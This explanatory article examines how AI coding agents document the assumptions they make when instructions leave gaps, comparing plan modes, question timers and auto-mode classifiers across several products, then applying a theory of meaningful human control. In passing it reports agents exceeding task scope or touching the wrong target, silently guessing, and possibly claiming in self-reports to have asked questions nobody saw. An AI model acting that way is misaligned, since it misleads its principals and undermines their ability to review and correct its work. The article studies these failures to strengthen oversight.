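# How AI agents record their assumptions for later human review

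## What it means for an agent to record an assumption

An assumption record is an AI agent's written account, for a person to read, of the choices it made without asking where its instructions left something open. It lets the agent keep working when nobody is available to answer questions. Such records matter more as people give agents long tasks, often several at once, and come back later to read what happened.

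### Agents and the gaps in their instructions

The programmer Willison, in *What is agentic engineering?*, defines agents as things that "run tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and a coding agent is one that both writes and executes code. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the loop runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software around the language model sends it the user's instruction as text. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, which is a request to, for example, list the files in a folder, edit a file or run a test. The software carries out the call, adds the result to the text and sends all of it back to the model. This can happen hundreds of times before the model replies with a final message, which ends the turn and returns control to the user. The message may report that the work is finished, or it may contain a question. In this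 basic loop, a question stops the work until someone replies.

Suppose the owner of an online shop in New York asks a coding agent to build a daily sales report. The owner is the principal, the person for whom the agent acts and whose intention counts. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) uses the same task to illustrate a gap in what the agent knows, namely which time zone defines a business day. If the shop's database stores order times in UTC, the international reference time, which is five hours ahead of New York in winter, an order placed at 9 p.m. on 31 January appears as 2 a.m. on 1 February. Whether it counts as a January sale depends on which time zone the report should use, and the owner didn't specify one.

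An underspecified task is one whose instruction omits something the agent needs in order to do it as the principal wants. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, identify such an omission by whether it leaves several valid but mutually inconsistent behaviours possible. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports that linguists regard underspecification as a common feature of human language. People who write for language models rely on this. They expect the model to fill gaps with common sense, so they write little, look at the output and add a line when something goes wrong. Yang and colleagues point out that this habit misses requirements that matter only under certain conditions. Writing everything down did not work well either, because performance fell by up to 19% as the researchers put more requirements into one prompt. Newer models probably cope better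 with long prompts than the 2024–25 models they tested, but people still cannot write down requirements they have not thought of.

Even short programming tasks have such gaps. In *AssumptionMiner*, Wu (2026) counted the assumptions in code for 180 of them. The code averaged under eleven lines but contained 3.8 assumptions per task on average, and never fewer than two. A language model compiled the list, and two developers checked a sixth of the tasks, keeping 109 of the 111 assumptions there. Wu counts something as an assumption if the prompt does not state it, the code behaves as if it holds, and some alternative would also satisfy the prompt but produce meaningfully different code, which in practice means different behaviour on at least one input. A business day in UTC meets all three conditions, and the order of 31 January is an input on which the behaviour differs.

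Wu's definition also includes engineering decisions that many principals would gladly leave to the agent, such as which algorithm to use. The term "interpretive choice" is narrower and covers only the agent's decisions about what an instruction meant where the instruction left that open.

### Four options at a gap

So far the time zone is only an uncertainty. It becomes an assumption when the agent picks an answer and builds on it. *An Exploratory Study on Automatic Identification of Assumptions* (2024) draws this distinction for software development in general. Before that point, the agent can search for the answer, ask and wait for a reply, guess silently, or guess and record the guess.

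If the agent searches, it reads the shop's settings and older reports. It may find that last year's monthly report groups orders by New York time, which settles the question without involving the owner. But searching takes time, and in the mathematical model of Wang and colleagues, a failed search never makes the next one more promising and usually makes it less so. The model also assumes that whatever a successful search finds is correct. In practice, the old report may have been written for another purpose or been wrong from the start. In that case the agent has only found evidence for a guess, and it should still record that guess.

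If the agent asks, it ends its turn with "Which time zone defines a business day?" An owner at the keyboard can answer in two words and get a correct report, but if the owner is asleep, there will be no report in the morning. Wang and colleagues study a version in which the question stays pending while the agent does work that doesn't depend on the answer, such as connecting to the database. The agent can also keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. A question queue extends the idea to many agents by storing their questions for a person to answer when free, while the agents continue other work.

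A silent guess is an interpretive choice that the agent makes but does not report. The agent groups orders by UTC date because the database does. The tests pass, and the final message reads "The daily sales report is ready and all tests pass." The message is true, but the late trade of 31 January is counted in February's total, and the owner has no reason to check. Wu calls such code "working-but-wrong".

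Agents guess readily. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five configurations of coding agents 2,208 prompts for operations work, such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release. The prompts varied in how clearly they specified the action, its target and its scope, and no person approved individual steps. The agent touched the wrong object or went further than the task required in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where it acted, depending on the configuration. These figures count wrong guesses whether or not the agent mentioned them afterwards.

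If the agent records its guess, it writes the same code and adds an account of the choice. The report is still ready in the morning and the totals are just as wrong, but the owner can discover this by reading a few lines of text. Wu notes that stating assumptions, unlike asking, requires nothing from the developer up front. The work comes later, when somebody has to read the account and perhaps redo what the agent built on the assumption. Whether recording is better than asking depends on how disruptive the question would be and how much work a repair would take.

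### What a useful entry contains

Here is how the agent might record its choice of UTC, with a useless version alongside.

| Part | Useful entry | Useless entry |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | The instruction asks for sales per business day and names no time zone. | – |
| Choice | A day runs from midnight to midnight UTC. | "Made reasonable assumptions about dates." |
| Alternatives | New York time; each customer's local time. | – |
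| Reason | The orders table uses UTC. I found no company setting and no earlier report that names a time zone. | – |
| What depends on it | All daily and monthly totals. In January, 212 of 1,940 orders would fall on another day under New York time. | – |
| How to reverse it | Change the time zone in the settings file and re-run the report (two minutes). Copies already sent out keep the old totals. | – |

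*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) describes a way to check whether a record needs each of its parts. The paper is about institutional decisions, such as accepting a label in a dataset, but the reader of those records is in the same position as the owner here. Using only the record and the items it cites, the reader must be able to explain the decision, see its limits, work through it again and challenge it. For each part, Brandes imagines a record without it and asks which of these things the reader could no longer do.

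The same test works on the sales entry. Without the gap, the owner cannot tell whether UTC came from the instruction or from the agent. Without the alternatives, the owner has no other options to pick from. The reason shows that the agent looked for a company setting and found none, so an owner who knows where the setting is can supply it. If the entry mentioned UTC but not what depends on it, the owner would not learn that the monthly totals had moved. If it didn't say how to undo the choice, an owner who disagreed would have to work out the repair alone.

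Wu's format has nearly the same fields: a description, a rationale, the alternatives and the lines of code affected. It adds a confidence score and a severity rating. It has no field for reversal, because the accompanying software rewrites the affected lines when the developer revises an entry. Human software teams keep a similar record, the architecture decision record, which Brandes describes as a short document giving the context, status and consequences of one design decision. Teams keep the old document on file when a later decision supersedes it.

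Many entries would fall between the two columns. "Daily totals use UTC" is true, and an owner who knows databases will notice the problem, but another owner will miss it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the similar example of the label "selected tool A", which records an outcome but omits the alternatives, the constraints and the evidence available at the time.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, measured how much information readers lose when reports lack detail. They had a language model answer factual questions about coding runs, once from the agent's reports and once from the full record of the run. Two people then examined a sample of the facts that the reports had failed to convey. By their weighted estimates, 55.4% and 59.2% of the shortfall came from facts that the report mentioned without enough detail to answer the question.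 Adding a bare mention to reports of this kind made no detectable difference to the answers. Adding supporting evidence raised the score by 0.189, on a scale from 0 to 1, over the mention alone. The size of that gain is uncertain, since the researchers knew the correct answers when they chose the evidence and the reader was a model. The facts also covered every kind of task state, from failed tests to open risks, rather than interpretive choices in particular. Still, the null result for bare mentions counts against any design that only requires the agent to mention each guess.

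A form with compulsory fields does not solve this. In Brandes's tests, a standard format checker rejected records that lacked a required field but accepted one whose claim, rule, scope, limits and route of challenge were all empty. Brandes adds that a false record passes every automatic check.

The timing of the record also matters. Brandes argues that a reader cannot tell a record written afterwards, even an accurate one, from a rationalisation. American courts apply a related rule to government agencies, judging them on the grounds they gave when they acted. Late recording is also a technical problem for coding agents, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Bolin explains that Codex replaces a long history with a shorter version once it passes a set limit. An agent that lists its assumptions at the end of a long run may be working from this shorter version, which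 may omit its decision to use UTC.

### The record, the log and the self-report

An agent's session leaves other traces that a person might mistake for an assumption record. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, distinguish between the agent's stated plan, the action log of its tool calls, and the self-report, which is the final message telling the user what it did. The agent writes the plan and the self-report, and the surrounding software keeps the log as the calls happen.

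The action log records what the agent did, but it doesn't mark which actions rested on an assumption. *AgentLogs* (2026) is a collection of 635,886 sessions of coding agents on GitHub, the code-hosting site, with an average of about 119 log entries per session. The logs contain the prompt, the model's reasoning text, and every tool call with its arguments and result. In the log of the sales report, the owner would find the database query, and someone who reads code would see that it groups orders by UTC date. Nothing would mark that line as the answer to an open question, though the reasoning text might discuss it somewhere. According to *Atlas* (2026), readers of a chronological log generally have to reconstruct how the choices relate and what followed from them.

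A self-report describes what the agent did. "Built the report and added twelve tests" is a fair self-report, even though it contains no interpretive choice. An assumption list, which is an assumption record in list form, often appears inside a final message, plan or specification, so it can share a page with a self-report. Both have the same weakness. A record written only by the party under scrutiny cannot establish that nothing is missing, a result that Brandes takes from earlier work on auditing agents. The owner can use the action log to confirm an entry about UTC, but not to find an entry the agent never wrote, unless the owner already suspects what to look for.

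### Before, during and after the work

A person may read an entry well after the agent writes it, and what their review can achieve depends on how far the work has gone by then.

In a plan review, the agent shows the owner what it intends to do and waits for approval or changes before starting work. If the plan contains the line "days run from midnight to midnight UTC", the owner can correct it before any work is lost. However, the plan can include only the assumptions the agent foresees. The agent may not learn that the database uses UTC until it begins to write the query, after the owner has approved the plan. Permission prompts, in which the owner approves a single command, do not reliably reveal such assumptions either. An owner can approve an edit to the query file without learning anything about the time zone.

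While the agent is working, the owner can answer a waiting question or open a running list of assumptions. By then the agent may have written the query and computed the daily totals but not the monthly summary. The effort needed for a correction depends on commitment, which is the share of the completed work that relies on the missing information. An agent has little commitment to UTC if it has spent its first hour on page layout, but a lot if it has already computed three years of totals.

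In after-the-fact review, a person reads the record after the agent has acted on its choices. This can still be useful. If the report never left the shop's own computer, the owner can change one setting, re-run it, and get the same report as if the agent had asked first. But if the agent e-mailed January's figures to an accountant, who used them to file a tax return, re-running the report won't correct the return, even though the entry is just as clear and the setting just as easy to change.

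Distance can cause a similar problem in a delegation chain, where an agent instructs other agents and the person is several steps from the work. If the owner's agent passes the database query to a helper, the helper makes the choice about UTC, and every summary between the helper and the owner has to include its entry for the owner to see it there.

Several conditions must hold for a later reading to give the principal real influence over the result. The agent must notice that it is guessing and write an entry that is true and specific enough to act on. The principal must then read that entry and recognise the wrong choice, possibly among dozens of right ones, while enough of the outcome can still be changed.

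## How current tools handle plans, assumptions and waiting questions

If the shop owner asks for the sales report and goes to bed, what the agent has done by morning depends on the product. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, will have changed no code if the owner left it in plan mode. Devin, Cognition's agent, will have started work after thirty seconds. Developers publish these rules in manuals, release notes and prompts. These documents describe what the software should do when a person doesn't reply, but not how often people reply or how many of its guesses an agent puts into a plan.

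### Plans that wait for approval

Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, has a plan mode that restricts what the agent can do. *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026) explains that the agent can search the code and read files and outside sources, including the structure of a database, but can change nothing except its own plan. In the sales report example, an agent that looks at the orders table while planning may find out that the times are in UTC before the owner approves anything, so the time zone is more likely to get into the plan.

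If the agent notices a gap in its information, it can call a tool named ask_user, which pauses the research and asks the owner a question with options to choose from. The agent then proposes a plan, and the owner refines it in conversation before the session switches to a mode that allows edits. On longer projects, an extension called Conductor asks the owner to confirm critical decisions at each milestone. Kipruto and colleagues mention no time limit on questions or plans, so either should still be waiting if the owner returns hours later.

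Plan mode in Claude Code follows similar steps. According to Anthropic, Claude reads files, runs commands to explore, and writes a plan for the owner to review. The owner can approve the plan and let the agent work in auto mode, approve it but check each edit, or keep planning and say what to change. The owner can also open the plan in a text editor and replace "UTC" with "New York time". Claude Code blocks edits until the owner approves, so the agent makes no edits if the owner doesn't reply. It doesn't enforce this block in interactive terminal sessions where the owner has made it possible to bypass all permission checks.

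A person can approve a plan by accident, because Shift+Tab normally switches between modes but approves the plan at the approval prompt. Anthropic tells users to press Esc first if they want to leave without approving. Anthropic also has an optional setting that lets a person approve the plan and clear the research and conversation that led to it. If the owner mentioned during planning that the accountant needs New York dates, and the plan doesn't repeat it, the agent loses that information when the context is cleared.

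All this helps only when plan mode is on. xAI's *Plan Mode* recommends it for unclear requirements and high-impact restructuring, and advises users to skip it for renames, obvious bug fixes and other changes with one clear path. xAI's agent can also enter plan mode by itself when a task looks ambiguous. Both depend on the user or the agent noticing the ambiguity at the start, and they may miss it in a task such as a daily sales report, which looks like it has one clear path.

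OpenAI built Codex's plan mode around conversation. The *plan prompt (#9975)* instructs the model to work in three phases and "chat your way" to a plan that is very detailed about both intent and implementation. To support this, Rao added a tool in *Feat* that lets the model ask questions mid-turn. Each call can include up to three questions, but the tool's description tells the model to prefer one unless several independent decisions block its progress.

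Cunningham, in *Agent IDE*, then documented the question tool as available only in Plan mode. The same change gave Default mode, the ordinary working mode, stronger instructions to get on with the task and an explicit statement that the tool was unavailable. So Codex could use this tool to ask the owner about the time zone only if the owner had picked Plan mode before the question came up. Outside Plan mode there was still some chance to intervene. According to OpenAI's *Codex CLI features*, a person at the terminal can watch Codex explain its plan before a change and approve or reject steps.

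Approving a plan leaves little record for a later reader. Plannotator, an independent program that shows agents' plans in a browser, returns the person's approval or comments to the agent. With Claude Code 2.1.287 or later, the agent ends its turn after submitting the plan and receives the decision later as a message. An approval applies only to the current session and doesn't record who gave it, according to Plannotator's warning. A team that wants to know in March who accepted UTC as the time zone in January has to save the plan elsewhere, such as alongside the code.

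### Plans that start by themselves

Google's other coding agent, Jules, works on a copy of the code on a remote machine. After setting up the copy, it shows a plan, and the owner can open each step, comment in a chat box and click to approve. A note in Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* says that if the owner navigates away, a timer will eventually approve the plan. Google doesn't say how long the timer runs. It presents the feature as a convenience, telling owners there is "no need to babysit".

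According to Cognition's *Interactive Planning*, Devin waits thirty seconds for feedback by default and then proceeds with its plan. A person reading at an ordinary speed can read about 120 words in that time, and a detailed plan from Devin often includes code excerpts and links to the places it cites. The owner can change the delay in the settings. For complex tasks, Cognition recommends a button labelled "Wait for my approval", which makes Devin wait for the owner's response before proceeding.

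Cognition's earlier announcement, *Devin 2.1* (2025), gives a different rule, under which Devin waits for approval when it is unsure about its plan and otherwise proceeds, accepting feedback while it works. Cognition also planned to retire the setting that controls whether Devin proceeds automatically. The manual still described a setting and a thirty-second default in July 2026, so Cognition either kept them or brought them back.

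The 2025 rule is more interesting because it reserves the person's attention for plans that need it. Devin rates its confidence as green, yellow or red at the start of a session and again after making a plan, and asks clarifying questions whenever the rating is not green. Cognition reports that sessions with a green rating were twice as likely as red ones to end in a merged pull request (a proposed code change that somebody accepted into the project). That is some evidence that the ratings track success. But a pull request that groups orders by UTC date can also pass every test and get merged, whether or not UTC was the right choice. An agent that hasn't considered time zones has no reason to lower its rating, so the rule would let that plan through.

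Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) describes a second agent that criticises and refines plans no person will review, before Jules runs any code. It reports that this lowered task failure rates by 9.5%. If that is a relative reduction, twenty failures in a hundred tasks would become about eighteen. The critic can plausibly catch a missing step or a wrong file, but it is much less likely to catch a wrong interpretive choice such as UTC, because the fact that makes the choice wrong may be known only to the owner and appear nowhere in the code or the instruction. At best, the critic can notice that the plan has settled something the instruction left open.

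With a timer, anyone who isn't watching can review the plan only after the agent has started work. The plan is still useful as an early record. Jules accepts messages at any point and updates its plan if needed, so an owner who wakes at six and reads the assumption "days run from midnight to midnight UTC" can still correct it.

### Claude Code's move to auto mode

In auto mode, Claude Code doesn't ask the person to approve routine actions. A second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, reviews them before they run and blocks those it classifies as dangerous or beyond the request. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode by default from 14 August 2026, while Enterprise customers and API users still had to opt in.

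The second stage began on 25 September, when the default reached interactive sessions that run through other cloud providers or have usage reporting switched off. A release shortly afterwards extended it to every plan and provider (Anthropic, 2026). *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) described that release, version 2.1.283, on 28 September. The often-repeated date of September 2026 is therefore right for the general default, but more than a month late for Pro, Max and Team subscribers. Users can still choose another mode, including plan mode. Scripted runs, which have no person at the keyboard, start in Manual mode from version 2.1.302 unless the script sets another mode.

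Anthropic's case for the change concerns permission prompts for single commands, which users approve almost by reflex. They reject 3% of these prompts, compared with 39% of plans. Auto mode also affects how Claude handles interpretive choices. Anthropic states that the mode "nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions", although Claude still asks when the prompt or a skill (a reusable set of instructions) explicitly relies on it doing so. In describing this nudge, Anthropic doesn't mention any instruction for Claude to record the guesses it makes instead of asking.

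This is a problem for plan review because the first option on the approval prompt is to approve the plan and continue in auto mode. If the agent discovers only then that the timestamps are in UTC, it is working in a mode that discourages questions. The owner could probably get it to ask by writing "ask me before you decide how to define a day" in the original prompt, but an owner who knew to write that could also have named the time zone.

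The classifier checks for a different kind of error. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists actions that are blocked by default, including deleting a stored resource that Claude didn't create and the user didn't name, changing where the agent uploads the project's code, and sending sensitive details to a recipient whom the user's message didn't authorise. For these actions, the classifier treats an omission in the instruction as a refusal. That rule covers some of the guesses about target and scope that Ji and colleagues tested, such as which branches to delete. It doesn't cover writing a query that groups orders by UTC date, which is an ordinary edit inside the project folder. According to Aleinikov, the classifier also doesn't receive what the agent's tools return, so a database result showing that the times are in UTC wouldn't reach it.

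The classifier can still help a late reader by leaving time to correct a mistake. If nobody asked the agent to e-mail January's figures to the accountant, the rule on sensitive details may stop the message, and the owner can then fix the totals before anyone relies on them. If the owner did ask for the e-mail, the figures go out with totals based on the wrong time zone.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way or asks the person. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code starts asking the person to approve actions. An unattended session can then wait hours for an answer about whether an action is safe, rather than about what the owner meant.

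### Where the tools write assumptions down

Of the products described so far, Jules comes closest to providing an assumption list. According to Google's guide, its plan includes "any assumptions or setup steps" along with the description and the breakdown into steps, so the agent has an obvious place to put the line about UTC. Google doesn't prescribe what an entry should contain, so one as vague as "assumes standard date handling" would satisfy the guide.

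Before its detailed plan, Devin gives an initial assessment that lists the relevant files, key findings and "implementation questions" separately. A question such as "Should a day follow the database's UTC times or New York time?" would show the owner the gap and two alternatives. The owner can open the links to cited code to check what the agent read. Cognition cautions that this first search uses an index of the project's main branch and may miss very recent changes. Devin might therefore miss a time-zone setting that a colleague added that morning, and truthfully report that it found none.

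Anthropic's guide to plan mode explains in some detail how to approve a plan but doesn't name assumptions as part of one. Neither does the announcement of Gemini CLI's plan mode, which says the agent can ask questions "instead of making assumptions or guessing your intent". Asking works while the person is there, but the announcement doesn't say what the agent should write when it has guessed anyway.

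Plannotator advises people to approve a plan only if it states the intended outcome, the boundaries, the important implementation choices, the risks and how the agent will validate the result. A reader who follows this advice would send back a plan for the sales report that didn't define a business day, provided they recognised the definition as an important choice.

When people skip the plan, the first record they see is usually the work itself. Anthropic suggests acceptEdits mode for people who prefer to review changes afterwards in an editor. Nuro, a vehicle company that Anthropic cites as an auto mode customer, runs agents overnight and has engineers review the finished pull requests in the morning. Like an action log, a list of changed lines doesn't show where the agent guessed.

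An entry in a file is safer than an entry in the conversation, which the agent may later see only as a summary. According to Anthropic, since 30 October 2026 Claude Code in the VS Code editor and the desktop app has summarised conversations of more than 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) when the person leaves them idle. A night's work can reach that length. If the temporary copy of the original on Anthropic's servers has expired by the time the owner asks in the morning what the agent assumed, the agent answers from the summary, which may omit the UTC decision, as with Codex.

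Other software can also alter the record. Claude Code lets users and organisations attach hooks, small programs that run at set points in a session. In cloud sessions of Cowork, a related Anthropic product, a hook that ran after a tool call could replace the person's answer to a question, or the plan returned by the planning step, before Claude read it. Anthropic stopped this in November 2026, and Claude now reads the originals. The change is small, but reviewing a plan is of little use if the agent can receive a different plan from the one the owner approved.

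### Questions with a deadline

Claude Code's AskUserQuestion tool lets the model ask the person multiple-choice questions during the work. But an unanswered question stops the work, as Tsukuboshi (2026) points out in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*.

Version 2.1.198 removed that drawback but created new problems. According to nocode.tech, after sixty seconds without a response the tool sent the model a message saying that the user might be away and adding "Proceed using your best judgment based on the context so far." The countdown appeared only in the last twenty seconds, so for the first forty the dialog gave no sign that it would time out. If a person had answered only part of a multi-part question before stepping away, the timeout submitted the incomplete answer.

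Since version 2.1.200, released on 3 July 2026, question dialogs no longer continue by themselves unless the person opts into an idle timeout, according to Anthropic's release notes. No permission mode approves the question tool automatically, not even the mode that bypasses permission checks, according to Anthropic's guide to permission modes. Together with the nudge in auto mode, this means that Claude now asks less often in a default session but waits for the answer when it does ask.

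When an agent asks a clarifying question in a program that another developer has built on Claude's agent software, execution pauses until the program returns a response, according to Anthropic. The developer has to show the question to someone, but can decide how the program treats an unanswered question. Anthropic narrowed that freedom slightly in November 2026, when Claude Code began rejecting answers from these programs that set an undocumented time-limit field for absent users.

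Codex has a comparable timer. *Codex Auto-Answers Questions* (Mercer, 2026) describes an optional field in Codex's question tool that lets the surrounding software resolve a question after a set interval. It covers the case in which Codex picks an answer to its own Plan mode question after sixty seconds. The guide comes from a company that sells tools for agents, so it is weaker evidence than OpenAI's own documentation, which it cites for the field. Mercer reports that at the end of July 2026 users were still asking OpenAI for a simple setting to turn the behaviour off.

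Mercer recommends two defences. The first is a standing instruction telling the agent to leave the field out and not to treat silence as approval. Some users report that this works, but others still see the field, since an instruction only influences the call the model produces. The second is a hook that deletes the field before the question reaches the screen. Mercer suggests testing the hook with a harmless question and a 75-second wait. Mercer thinks turning off the question tool altogether would be a mistake, because Codex may then guess without asking.

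A smaller product, Gamecraft, offers the timer as an openly labelled option. Its agent suggests answers to each follow-up question, and if the person doesn't react, the software selects the first suggestion. The wait can be set from 1 to 300 seconds, with a default of 60, and a countdown appears on the suggestion that will be selected. This is more transparent than the dialog in Claude Code 2.1.198, because the person can see which answer will be selected if they don't respond. Still, the agent wrote the suggestions and chose which one to put first, so the software fills in the agent's own preference when the person doesn't answer.

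These timers waste useful information. By the time a question appears, the agent has noticed the gap, which it doesn't do when it guesses silently, and has usually written down the alternatives. If it then chose UTC and reported "I asked which time zone defines a business day, had no answer and used UTC", the owner would have most of a good entry. The message in version 2.1.198 requested only the model's best judgment, not such a report. The action log should contain the question and the missing answer, since asking is a tool call like any other. Unlike with a silent guess, the owner could find exactly where the agent guessed, but only by opening the log.

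Mercer accepts that an agent without timers may wait forever. He proposes that if nobody answers, the agent may take the narrowest option for read-only research choices, but should stop for writes, external messages, purchases, permission changes, deletions and any widening of scope. This rule is easy to apply, but it depends on the kind of action rather than how hard the action is to undo. Editing the sales query is a write, so the agent would stop all night over a choice that takes two minutes to reverse. A read-only choice can also waste hours if the agent analyses the wrong set of orders.

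### Questions that stay open while the work continues

If an agent has other work to do, a question queue lets it avoid choosing between stopping and guessing within a minute. OpenAI moved towards this in September 2026. *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (Vaughan, 2026) describes asynchronous questions, which the agent can ask without stopping to wait for a reply, and the guidance OpenAI wrote on them for its model GPT-6 Astra.

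Two corrections that OpenAI made around this time show where such a design can fail. One tightened the guidance to require plain prose in questions, because the model can't put images in them. The other addressed a more serious problem. In sessions that run without a screen, such as an automatic step after each code change, the software may remove the question tool, but the guidance still told the model how to ask asynchronously. Vaughan describes the danger as a model that invents the delivery of a question nobody will ever see. Such an agent would carry on as though an answer might come, and might even say in its self-report that it had asked. Under the corrected guidance, the model checks whether the tool is present and, if not, asks in the ordinary way and waits. That could stop an unattended run, but the stop would be visible.

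Claude Code's cloud sessions had a related fault that affected requests from connected services rather than the agent's own questions. When a service asked the person to fill in a form, the session cancelled the request without showing it. Anthropic added a card for these forms on 31 October 2026, and a few days later added one for links that a service asks the person to open. An agent's queued questions would likewise be useless in any session that had no place to display them.

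When a person sends Claude Code an answer or correction while it is working, the message may wait in a separate queue, and Claude Code shows it in grey until the model receives it. In September 2026 Anthropic added a key that sends all waiting messages at once by interrupting the current turn, and then changed it so that running tools move to the background instead of being cut off. An owner who spots "UTC" at night can use the key to reach the agent before the monthly summary, without losing a database import that is running.

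Delivery is harder still in a delegation chain. Anthropic's release notes from November 2026 list three relevant changes. A message to a running background agent now arrives earlier because the agent's current command no longer blocks it. A person can reopen a finished helper and write to it, even after a restart. If the classifier fails to return a verdict on a helper's action, the main view now shows a notice, where previously it showed nothing. None of these changes shows the owner the helper's interpretive choices, but a person can now go back to the agent that wrote the query and ask about them.

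### When silence means no

Anthropic treats dangerous commands in the opposite way to questions with timers. Since 23 September 2026, Claude Code has denied file deletions it considers dangerous if nobody answers the prompt within two minutes. It then suggests that Claude rewrite the command, and the session continues. A setting added in November immediately refuses any action that would wait for permission, so the agent has to find another way. Scripted runs in Manual mode also refuse actions that need approval, unless the developer has arranged for approval in advance.

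If nobody answers a request to approve an action, refusal is a good default because the agent can usually skip the action. This default doesn't work for a question about meaning. For example, an agent can't produce daily totals without a time zone to define a business day. If nobody specifies one, the agent can stop, do other work first, or choose one itself. A rule that silence never counts as consent excludes only the last option.

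An agent could produce both versions of the totals, or finish the report but hold back the e-mail to the accountant. The work would continue, and the owner could still make the decision in the morning. The rules in these products apply to whole plans, single questions and single commands, so arrangements like these depend on the agent's judgement or the owner's instructions.

| Design | When the person sees the choice | Does work wait? | What silence means |
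|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, plan mode | Before any edit, if the plan mentions it | Yes | No edits; Google's announcement gives no time limit |
| Claude Code, plan mode | Before any edit, if the plan mentions it | Yes, unless the session can bypass permissions | No edits |
| Jules, plan | Before any code, if the person stays | Until a timer of unstated length runs out | Approval |
| Devin, plan | Before any code, if the person is quick | Thirty seconds by default | Approval |
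| Claude Code, auto mode | Usually in the finished work | No, unless the agent asks | The agent's guess stands |
| Claude Code, question dialog | During the work | Yes, by default since version 2.1.200 | Nothing; with the optional timeout, the agent continues |
| Codex, question with a time limit | During planning | Until the limit, for example sixty seconds | Codex picks an answer |
| Gamecraft, timed follow-up question | During the work | One to 300 seconds | The agent's first suggestion |
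| Codex, asynchronous question | During the work | No | Unclear |
| Claude Code, dangerous deletion | Before the command runs | Two minutes | Refusal |

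## Theory: when a recorded guess can replace a question

An owner who goes to bed while the agent builds the sales report cannot answer its questions during the night. Whether the owner still controls the result depends on what they can change after reading the record in the morning. Philosophers who study autonomous machines have an account of control that covers people who are absent while the machine acts, and decision theory offers a way to compare asking a question now with correcting a wrong guess later.

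### What control requires

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Campaigners and several governments wanted people, not computers, to stay in control of decisions to use lethal force and to remain morally responsible for them. But policy-makers and designers had no detailed theory of such control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions for it, which they called tracking and tracing.

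They argue that being present, or "in the loop", isn't enough for control. A person may influence one part of a process but not the part that matters morally, or may have so little information that the job amounts to pressing a button when a light goes on. Permission prompts can put the shop owner in that position. On this account, a person can also have control while separated by technology and time from the effects of what they set in motion, so the fact that the owner is asleep doesn't settle whether the owner has control.

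A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts. This means it would have acted differently if those reasons or facts had been different. The idea comes from the philosopher Nozick, who used it to define knowledge. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the condition with an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It sorted new pictures correctly, but only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

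A silent guess about the time zone has the same defect. If the owner wants UTC, the totals are right, but the agent chose UTC because the database uses it and would have written the same query for an owner who wanted New York time. The result matches the owner's intention but doesn't depend on it. Recording the guess creates that dependence if an owner who wanted New York time would have read the entry, objected and received a different report. The agent and the review together then track the owner's intention, even though the agent alone doesn't. If the owner would never have opened the record, the result still doesn't depend on the owner's intention, however good the guess was.

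The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be able to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for those effects. This can fail even when many careful people are involved, because no single person may have both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and commanders who accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon. In the shop, the owner answers to the tax office for January's figures, but only the agent's code shows that January ended at 7 p.m. New York time.

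Tracing helps identify who was at fault, but its main purpose is prevention, because it requires someone along the chain who can and will act before the harm occurs. A pilot should check whether an aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do, and tracing also gives the designers of those systems a duty not to make that check unduly difficult. A thirty-page list of assumptions would make the shop owner's check difficult.

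Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven were concerned with moral reasons and grave harms, while a time zone is usually a bookkeeping matter. But their account also allows for lower stakes, because the degree of responsiveness it requires varies with the setting. For example, a robot in healthcare should respond more readily to a user's distress than one in a commercial setting.

### Five conditions for a later review

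Applying the counterfactual test to the morning review gives five conditions, which extend the philosophers' account and are not part of it. If the owner had wanted New York time, the review would have changed the report only if:

1. the agent noticed that the instruction left the time zone open;
2. it recorded its choice where the owner would look;
3. the owner read the entry;
4. the owner understood it well enough to recognise a wrong choice;
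5. the owner could still reverse the choice and enough of what followed from it.

Each condition depends on the ones before it. If an agent never notices the gap, it has nothing to record, so a more careful reader or an easier way to undo the work doesn't help. Failing the last condition does just as much damage, because an owner who fully understands the entry still can't use it to correct the work once the choice can't be reversed.

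Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five conditions holds nine times in ten, given that the earlier ones hold. All five then hold in 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of cases. If the agent notices only three gaps in ten and the other conditions are unchanged, the figure falls to about 20%. Perfecting the other four would raise it only to 30%. A clearer layout for the assumption list therefore helps little if the agent overlooks most of its guesses.

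This reasoning applies only to corrections prompted by the record. An owner may also notice that January's sales look low and find the error without any entry.

The tracing condition alone is easier to meet than all five, because it requires only that somebody be in a position to understand. An owner who ignored a short, clear list was in that position, so other people might blame the owner for the wrong totals, much as they blame a drunk driver for a crash because the driver chose to drink. But the unread list did not make the report more responsive to the owner's wishes. A record can therefore make a person responsible for a result without giving that person any influence over it.

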